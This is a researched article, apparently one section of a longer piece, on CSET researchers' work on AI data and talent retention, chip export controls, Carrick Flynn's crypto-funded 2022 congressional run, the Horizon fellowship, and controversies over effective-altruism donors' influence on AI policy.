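Flynn's other subject was the popular idea that China would win because it had more data, which Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding had already disputed in their 2018 review. *Messier than Oil*, a brief that CSET lists among his papers, adds a way to compare countries, which is to take one application at a time and ask which country first has data cleaned, labelled and prepared for training. It also suggests that newer methods might reduce the need for real-world data, though it was unclear how far they would suit military uses. The brief doesn't say which country is ahead in any particular weapon, and armies are unlikely to publish the data needed to find out.

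### Whether foreign researchers stay

Zwetsloot studied a similar fear, held by many politicians, that foreign students were learning AI at American universities and then taking their skills home. CSET published his team's main study, *Keeping Top AI Talent in the United States*, in December 2019. The team collected data on the careers of 2,000 recent AI PhD graduates from US universities, analysed 43,000 immigration records of AI professionals and drew on several surveys.

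About 90% of the international AI PhD graduates took a job in the United States, and more than 80% stayed for at least five years. Over 90% of the Chinese graduates stayed, compared with about 75% of the Europeans. Fewer than a fifth of those who left went to China, which implies that fewer than 4% of all the international graduates moved there within five years.

The biggest gap in the study is master's students. US universities were producing about 44,000 international master's graduates a year in AI-related fields and only 3,000 PhDs, but no government survey tracked where the master's graduates went. Zwetsloot acknowledged this uncertainty in *Is the U.S. Losing Top Tech Talent and Global Competitiveness?*, but said almost all the available evidence contradicted the belief that retention was falling. A later CSET brief found a similar pattern across science and engineering over a longer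 period. Its main result, as reported in OODA Loop's *Opportunities for Advantage*, was that about 77% of the 178,000 international PhDs who graduated between 2000 and 2015 were still in the country in 2017.

For *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent* (2020), Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot emailed 2,325 recent AI PhDs from leading American programmes to find out why people stayed in the United States or left. Only 254 (11%) replied. Among non-citizens working in the United States, 60% reported significant difficulties with the immigration system, compared with 12% of those working as non-citizens in other countries. Of the 43 respondents who had left the United States, a third called the immigration system extremely relevant to their decision, but more cited job opportunities or family.

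The sample probably leans towards people who stayed. Aiken and colleagues had trouble finding addresses for graduates in China, who made up 17% of the people they couldn't find and 1% of those they could. They also reached too many academics. In a footnote, they report that 71% of the 21 respondents born in China saw some chance of returning there eventually. That is only about 15 people, and "some chance" is a low bar, but the reassuring five-year stay rates can't rule out later returns.

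Zwetsloot also compared the two countries' universities. CSET's summary says that China has produced more PhDs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics than the United States every year since the mid-2000s. A count of degrees doesn't measure how good the graduates are. The American count also includes foreign graduates, who help the United States only if they stay or keep working with Americans, so Zwetsloot's stay rates matter here too.

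### The security argument about Chinese students

In 2018 the Trump administration seriously discussed banning all Chinese students. Supporters of tight restrictions feared that these students would pass on knowledge with military uses. Senator Tom Cotton claimed that many were returning to China with advanced training in fields like AI, and Zwetsloot responded by citing the stay rates.

That answers the complaint that students go home, but stay rates don't measure spying or other help that people give China while living in America. Zwetsloot told Brookings that since the 1990s China had encouraged its researchers abroad to keep "serving the country by multiple means", for example through short working visits.

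He answered this part of the argument by saying that a broad ban might backfire. Companies short of researchers would open laboratories abroad, including in China, and could transfer more technology that way. Other rich countries would also take the students America rejected. He admitted that nobody had worked out whether the losses would exceed the gains. He favoured narrower measures instead, such as collecting more public information on how technology leaks and coordinating restrictions with allies. This seems sensible, but his evidence for it is much thinner than his evidence on stay rates.

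### Use in government

At a Commerce Department meeting in July 2020, Flynn and Khan presented their proposals to a committee that advises on export controls. This is the clearest record of officials hearing this work, though it is harder to show that they changed anyone's mind.

Some of the policies predate Flynn's brief, which appeared in February 2020. IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* recounts that the Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government in 2019 to block sales to China of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, the most advanced photolithography tools. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory panel, had recommended controls on chip-making machines by mid-January 2020, according to Abdelhady (2020), in *National Security Commission on AI Recommends Export Controls on Semiconductor Hardware*. But CSET's *R&D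 Funding Will Help U.S. Retain AI Lead Over China* notes that Matheny sat on the commission while he ran CSET, and Flynn thanked him for his help with the brief. The commission and CSET could easily have influenced each other before either published its ideas.

The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) also addressed questions that Zwetsloot had worked on. It found that non-citizens earned nearly half of new PhDs in AI-relevant fields at US universities, and that China produced more such PhDs than the United States. But government economists could have reached these findings without him.

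### Chip controls and immigration since then

In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted advanced chips and the machines used to make them. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a September 2025 journal article on the lessons of the Cold War, described the second Trump administration as keeping and expanding the controls.

Flynn's choice of target has held up well. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, can make 5-nanometre chips with older machines, but AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) cites estimates that its process costs 40–50% more than that of its Taiwanese rival TSMC, and that as few as 20% of the chips work. Khan and Flynn underestimated the older machines, expecting the EUV ban to hold China at 7 nanometres, but they had also recommended blocking many of them. CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) identifies access to these machines as the real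 weakness in the controls. It also discusses reports of a Chinese EUV prototype, which won't be commercially viable before 2030. Khan had predicted in 2020 that China would need at least a decade to develop leading equipment.

Washington moved away from the strategy of dependence. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the United States should seek "as large of a lead as possible". CNAS (2023) objected that the United States would do better to keep China reliant on American technology. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* argues that broad, unilateral American controls sped up China's efforts to replace American machines. Khan had told the Commerce committee that acting without full support from allies would be "worse than doing nothing at all". Triolo, in *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence*, describes gradually widening controls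 and Chinese countermeasures involving critical minerals, much as Leung and her co-authors had feared.

Immigration policy has moved away from Zwetsloot's advice, which was to make it easier for graduates to stay. EA Crux Project's *AI Talent Concentration* lists a $100,000 fee for the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, from September 2025, up from $2,000–$5,000. Retention has nevertheless stayed high, at nearly 80% for top AI researchers according to the National Security Policy Center (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) followed up 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who were at US institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at US institutions and only ten at Chinese companies or universities. But these people had established themselves before the new fee, so their choices are weak evidence about students who are now deciding whether to come.

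## After CSET: a campaign for Congress, a fellowship programme and leadership posts

Flynn and Zwetsloot both left CSET for work that depended heavily on donors from effective altruism. Flynn ran for Congress in 2022 and lost, although a cryptocurrency billionaire's political committee spent more than $11 million supporting him. Zwetsloot co-founded an institute that pays technical experts to work in government offices and think tanks. Critics of both projects objected that a few very rich people were gaining too much influence over public policy.

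### Flynn's campaign in Oregon

Flynn moved back to Oregon, where he grew up, when the pandemic began in 2020. The state gained a new congressional seat, the 6th district, after that year's census, and he entered the Democratic primary for it in early 2022.

Flynn said he was running to work on pandemic prevention. He had worked on the subject since 2015 and helped write a policy that ended up in a White House proposal, as VanderHart (2022) reported in *What does a crypto tycoon want with Oregon’s new congressional district?* for Oregon Public Broadcasting. Congress then dropped the plan from the 2021 infrastructure bill. Flynn called this "insanity" and said he wanted to go back and get that part right.

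AI hardly figured in the campaign. Flynn's website listed even pandemics below technology jobs, universal health care and bipartisanship. His opponents ignored AI too. After the vote, a supporter noted in *Some potential lessons from Carrick’s congressional bid* that nobody had attacked Flynn for writing about superintelligence with Bostrom.

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who had been Flynn's boss at Oxford and was by then awarding Open Philanthropy's biosecurity grants, asked effective altruists to donate to Flynn's campaign. His February 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum was called "The best $5,800 I've ever donated (to pandemic prevention)". At the time, $5,800 was the most one person could legally give a candidate for a primary and a general election combined. After going through a list of probabilities, he told readers to donate if they thought Flynn's victory would "produce more good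 things in the world than $50 million worth of donations". He thought this bar was easy to clear, because Congress had spent almost $5 trillion the year before.

If a victory is worth $50 million, a $5,800 gift breaks even when it raises the chance of victory by $5,800 ÷ $50,000,000, or about 0.012 percentage points, a change too small for anyone to measure. The $50 million also has to be the added value of electing Flynn over whoever would otherwise hold the seat, and another Democrat might have supported pandemic prevention too.

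Many readers gave anyway. *Choosing causes re Flynn for Oregon*, a Forum post written after the primary, estimated that individual effective altruists had donated about $900,000. One donor commented on the post that he had known Flynn's chances "weren't great" but had still thought it was a strong opportunity. Before donating, he had talked to two members of the campaign team and read about the district.

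### The money and the objections

Much more money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the 30-year-old head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a prominent effective altruist. He provided most of the funds for Protect Our Future, a super PAC, which is a type of US political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on an election but may not coordinate with the candidate. Two other super PACs supported Flynn, and both had taken money from Bankman-Fried or his committee, according to Willamette Week's *Three Political Action Committees Supporting Democratic Candidate Carrick Flynn Are All Backed...*. ProPublica's *Carrick Flynn For Oregon* (2022) gives the figure for Flynn's own campaign.

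| Spender | Spent for Flynn | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Protect Our Future | $11.4 million | Mostly Bankman-Fried |
| House Majority PAC | Nearly $1 million | Various donors, including $6 million from Bankman-Fried |
| Justice Unites Us | $846,000 | Protect Our Future, its only donor |
| Flynn's own campaign | $1.1 million | Donors mostly from outside Oregon |

Justice Unites Us is the most troubling of these. Its stated mission was to support Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders in politics, yet it had spent money on only one candidate, Flynn, who is white. Because it began spending in April, it did not have to name its donor until 20 May, three days after the primary. Voters therefore had no way of knowing that the money came from Bankman-Fried's super PAC. In its filing, Justice Unites Us first named a health care group that knew nothing about the donation. It corrected the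 filing after Willamette Week asked about this, and called the mistake a typo.

House Majority PAC has close ties to House Democratic leaders and normally stays out of primaries. When six of Flynn's rivals jointly condemned its support for him, the PAC answered only that backing Flynn was a step towards a Democratic majority. Some opponents suspected that party leaders had traded their support for a share of Bankman-Fried's fortune. His $6 million gift fits that suspicion but doesn't prove it, since he had already given $5.2 million to Joe Biden's 2020 campaign and had other reasons to help Democrats.

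The rivals also objected to the choice of candidate. Andrea Salinas, a state representative and the front-runner, said it "felt like a slap in the face", as Grisales reported in *Bitter feuds and crypto ties* for NPR. She was one of three women of colour in the race, all with experience in local office. Another, the former county commissioner Loretta Smith, said white men could attract money with less experience. Cody Reynolds said that "democracy is dead" if Flynn won, although he was putting $2.7 million into his own campaign.

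Matt West, an engineer at Intel, alleged in a complaint to the Federal Election Commission that Protect Our Future could not have released its ads so quickly unless Flynn had given it special access to campaign footage. Flynn's campaign denied this. Flynn said he had never talked to Bankman-Fried or anyone at the super PAC, and guessed that its backers simply wanted a win on biosecurity.

The two camps had some visible links. Bankman-Fried's brother Gabe ran Guarding Against Pandemics, an advocacy group that endorsed Flynn, and Michael Sadowsky, the president of Protect Our Future, had donated to Flynn's campaign. These links don't contradict Flynn's denial, because Snyder-Beattie had made the case for him on a public website, and a donor who cared about pandemics could have learned about him there without a private conversation.

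### The result

Flynn came a distant second on 17 May. Oregon's official *May 17, 2022, Primary Election Abstract of Votes* (2022) records 13,052 votes for him and 26,101 for Salinas, who beat him in all five counties.

Flynn's campaign and its outside supporters spent about $14 million, or roughly $1,070 per vote. Willamette Week's *A Crypto Billionaire’s Campaign Spending Achieved Little in Oregon* gives a higher figure, "more than $1,200", based on an earlier count. Counting took a while, and GameTimePA's *2022 Oregon U.S. House* (2022) still showed Flynn with 12,499 votes on 27 May. By Willamette Week's figures, Salinas and her supporters spent about $101 per vote, around a tenth of the figure for Flynn on either count.

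The money probably had some effect. Flynn was almost unknown in January and finished ahead of seven other candidates, including a sitting state representative. A Forum discussion, *Early spending research and Carrick Flynn*, cited political science research suggesting that donations may not change many results but may be a little more useful to obscure candidates.

But advertising couldn't make up for weak local support. According to Willamette Week, Flynn never tried to meet the mayor of Salem, the district's largest city, and he alienated environmentalists by attacking protections for the spotted owl. On election night, Willamette Week's *Crypto-Backed Oregon Congressional Candidate Loses to Andrea Salinas* reported that Protect Our Future had also spent more than $800,000 attacking Salinas in the last days of the campaign.

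*Some potential lessons from Carrick’s congressional bid*, written by a supporter in May 2022, was still fairly optimistic. Flynn had come second despite his recent arrival, lack of a political record and sparse voting history (two of the previous 30 elections). A future candidate could avoid these problems by holding local office first. The post argued that voters had disliked the cryptocurrency connection but had not minded effective altruism, and that the movement had escaped most of the bad press. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, so the connection did effective altruism far more harm than the post expected.

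A local Democratic organiser replied that voters had seen Flynn's ads constantly but still didn't know what he had done. His website claimed that he had directed a billion dollars to health programmes, and people asked the organiser how and with whom he had done it. Election filings showed fewer than ten contributions from Oregonians outside his family, compared with more than 750 for Salinas. The organiser thought the same money would have done more for pandemic prevention if donors had used it to win over Salinas. Another Forum user answered that this was far from certain, and nobody in the exchange had good evidence on whether lobbying works better than funding a candidate.

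After the November general election, another Forum user, alexrichard, argued that Flynn would probably have lost it even if he had won the primary. Salinas was leading the Republican by only 2.4 points in a partial count. This is a serious problem for Snyder-Beattie's calculation, because Flynn would have had to win the general election to pass any laws.

The EA Forum's entry on Flynn lists no post he has held since 2022. It still describes him as an affiliate of FHI, which has closed, so the entry is out of date and he may well have taken another job.

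AI itself was a reason for large political spending in the 2026 midterms. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* describes $100 million super PACs, most prominently Leading the Future, which is backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By mid-2026 one of Leading the Future's subsidiaries had spent more than $4.4 million against a single pro-safety candidate, Alex Bores, according to *The Influence Machine*, while a group with funding from Anthropic had spent $602,208 supporting him.

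### Zwetsloot and the Horizon fellowships

Zwetsloot moved from CSET to CSIS in October 2021 and co-founded the Horizon Institute for Public Service in 2022. The idea came from recruiting staff for CSET. Many applicants knew the technology well but had no policy experience, which made hiring them risky. It was often easier to hire policy specialists and teach them the basics of AI. He could find few programmes to give technical people a start in policy, as he explained in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023).

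Horizon's fellowship works in three stages:

1. Fellows take about ten weeks of part-time training, mostly online, in how policymaking works and how to write for policymakers.
2. They talk to government offices and think tanks, and a placement goes ahead if both sides want it.
3. They work there full time, usually for one or two years, while Horizon pays them.

A 1970 law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, lets non-profits pay the salaries of people working in Congress or federal agencies. For 2026, Horizon offered $113,000 a year to fellows and the equivalent of $75,000 a year to junior fellows, whose placements last six months, according to PCDN's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*. Zwetsloot said he didn't want to pay too much, because that would attract people who would never accept a government salary afterwards.

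Horizon says in a job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate*, that the fellowship has placed more than 100 experts. Horizon also reports that over 90% of former fellows have gone on to full-time work in policy and government. Binghamton University repeats this figure in *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). The fellows were already interested enough in policy to choose the fellowship, so some would have found such jobs without it.

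Open Philanthropy incubated the fellowship before Horizon existed as a separate organisation and put almost $3 million into the first round, but Zwetsloot said he ran it independently. Horizon then had to raise money more widely. Tax filings show $30.1 million in grants from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. The largest share, $11.8 million (39%), came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Open Philanthropy's main donors, Moskovitz and Tuna. The couple's actual share could be higher or lower, because another $6.5 million came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on money from many wealthy donors. Horizon says it takes no government or corporate money, according to the funding guide fundsforNGOs.

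### The charge of a donor network

In October 2023 Horizon was the main subject of a long Politico investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023). It reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Open Philanthropy was also funding CSET, RAND and other think tanks that advised the same politicians.

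One critic in the article, Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought the network would turn lawmakers' attention from present harms, such as bias and loss of privacy, to speculative disasters. She also feared it would promote licences for advanced AI that only a few large companies could obtain. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, saw a conflict of interest, since Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the congressional ethics office, wanted full disclosure of who was backing the fellows.

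Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said it did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or steer fellows towards particular offices. He did not tell Bordelon how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. The next month he told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon refuses donations from people who want to use the fellowship to influence specific policies. Tessa Baker, by then CSET's spokesperson, said the centre had "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations, and that some of its researchers emphasised harms already happening.

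The suspicion of a profit motive is the weakest part of the case. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy, and in 2025 he transferred his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson argued that rules for the most advanced models would cost rich companies the most. That doesn't fully answer Raji, because a large company can pay more for a licence than a small one and still benefit if the small one can't pay at all. But Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had publicly opposed licensing, which would be odd if the company were secretly trying to bring it about.

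The worry about shared beliefs is harder to dismiss, because a donor who funds people with similar concerns doesn't need to give them orders. Bordelon found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy listed people who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks" among the applicants it would consider. In the same document, Open Philanthropy said it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. The wording about shared interests later disappeared from Horizon's website. Zwetsloot's rule against donors with policy aims is useful, but it doesn't determine who applies or whom Horizon selects.

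Both sides agreed that the network had grown because Congress lacked technical staff. Zwetsloot said government needed its own experts partly so that corporate lobbyists would not overpower it, and hoped that fellowships would one day be unnecessary. That is still some way off, since in October 2026 members of the House apparently employed nobody who worked only on AI (Irwin, 2026, *Is a new job in Rep. Moran’s office a sign...*). If Horizon stopped sending fellows, some offices would probably rely more on lobbyists, and the companies have many. A later Politico report, *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, described a campaign led by IBM and Meta, with Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz among the participants.

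Later criticism has focused on export controls, the subject of Flynn's work at CSET. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* identified two Horizon fellows who had worked on them, one at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the other at the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls. It also noted that Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, had hosted a fellow before he introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American customers priority in buying advanced chips. His office did not answer when asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill, so any connection is unconfirmed. Horizon replied that host offices decide what fellows do. It had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, and some fellows had published essays against the more apocalyptic claims about AI.

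CSET's staff faced a similar complaint. While Matheny was at the White House, he used the 1970 law to bring in Buchanan, who had been running a CSET project, to help with AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed it, according to documents obtained for the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz complained to federal agencies that such appointments let AI fellows shape policy for their funders' benefit. Buchanan said that he had followed every ethics rule and reported only to Biden and senior White House staff, and that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

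By September 2026 the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism itself for promoting AI "doom". Critics called the attacks a distraction from growing public concern about AI, according to *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026).

### Toner and Matheny

Toner and Matheny reached more senior positions than Flynn or Zwetsloot. Toner joined OpenAI's board in 2021 and was one of the directors who removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. She left the board after he returned, and she has led CSET since September 2025. Matheny left the White House in June 2022 and became chief executive of RAND, a much larger research organisation. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity, to spend at his discretion. That year he also joined the trust that helps choose Anthropic's directors.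 RAND said that he had no financial interest in Anthropic and that funders could not influence RAND's findings. In October 2023 he told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" that he expected from the White House the following week.
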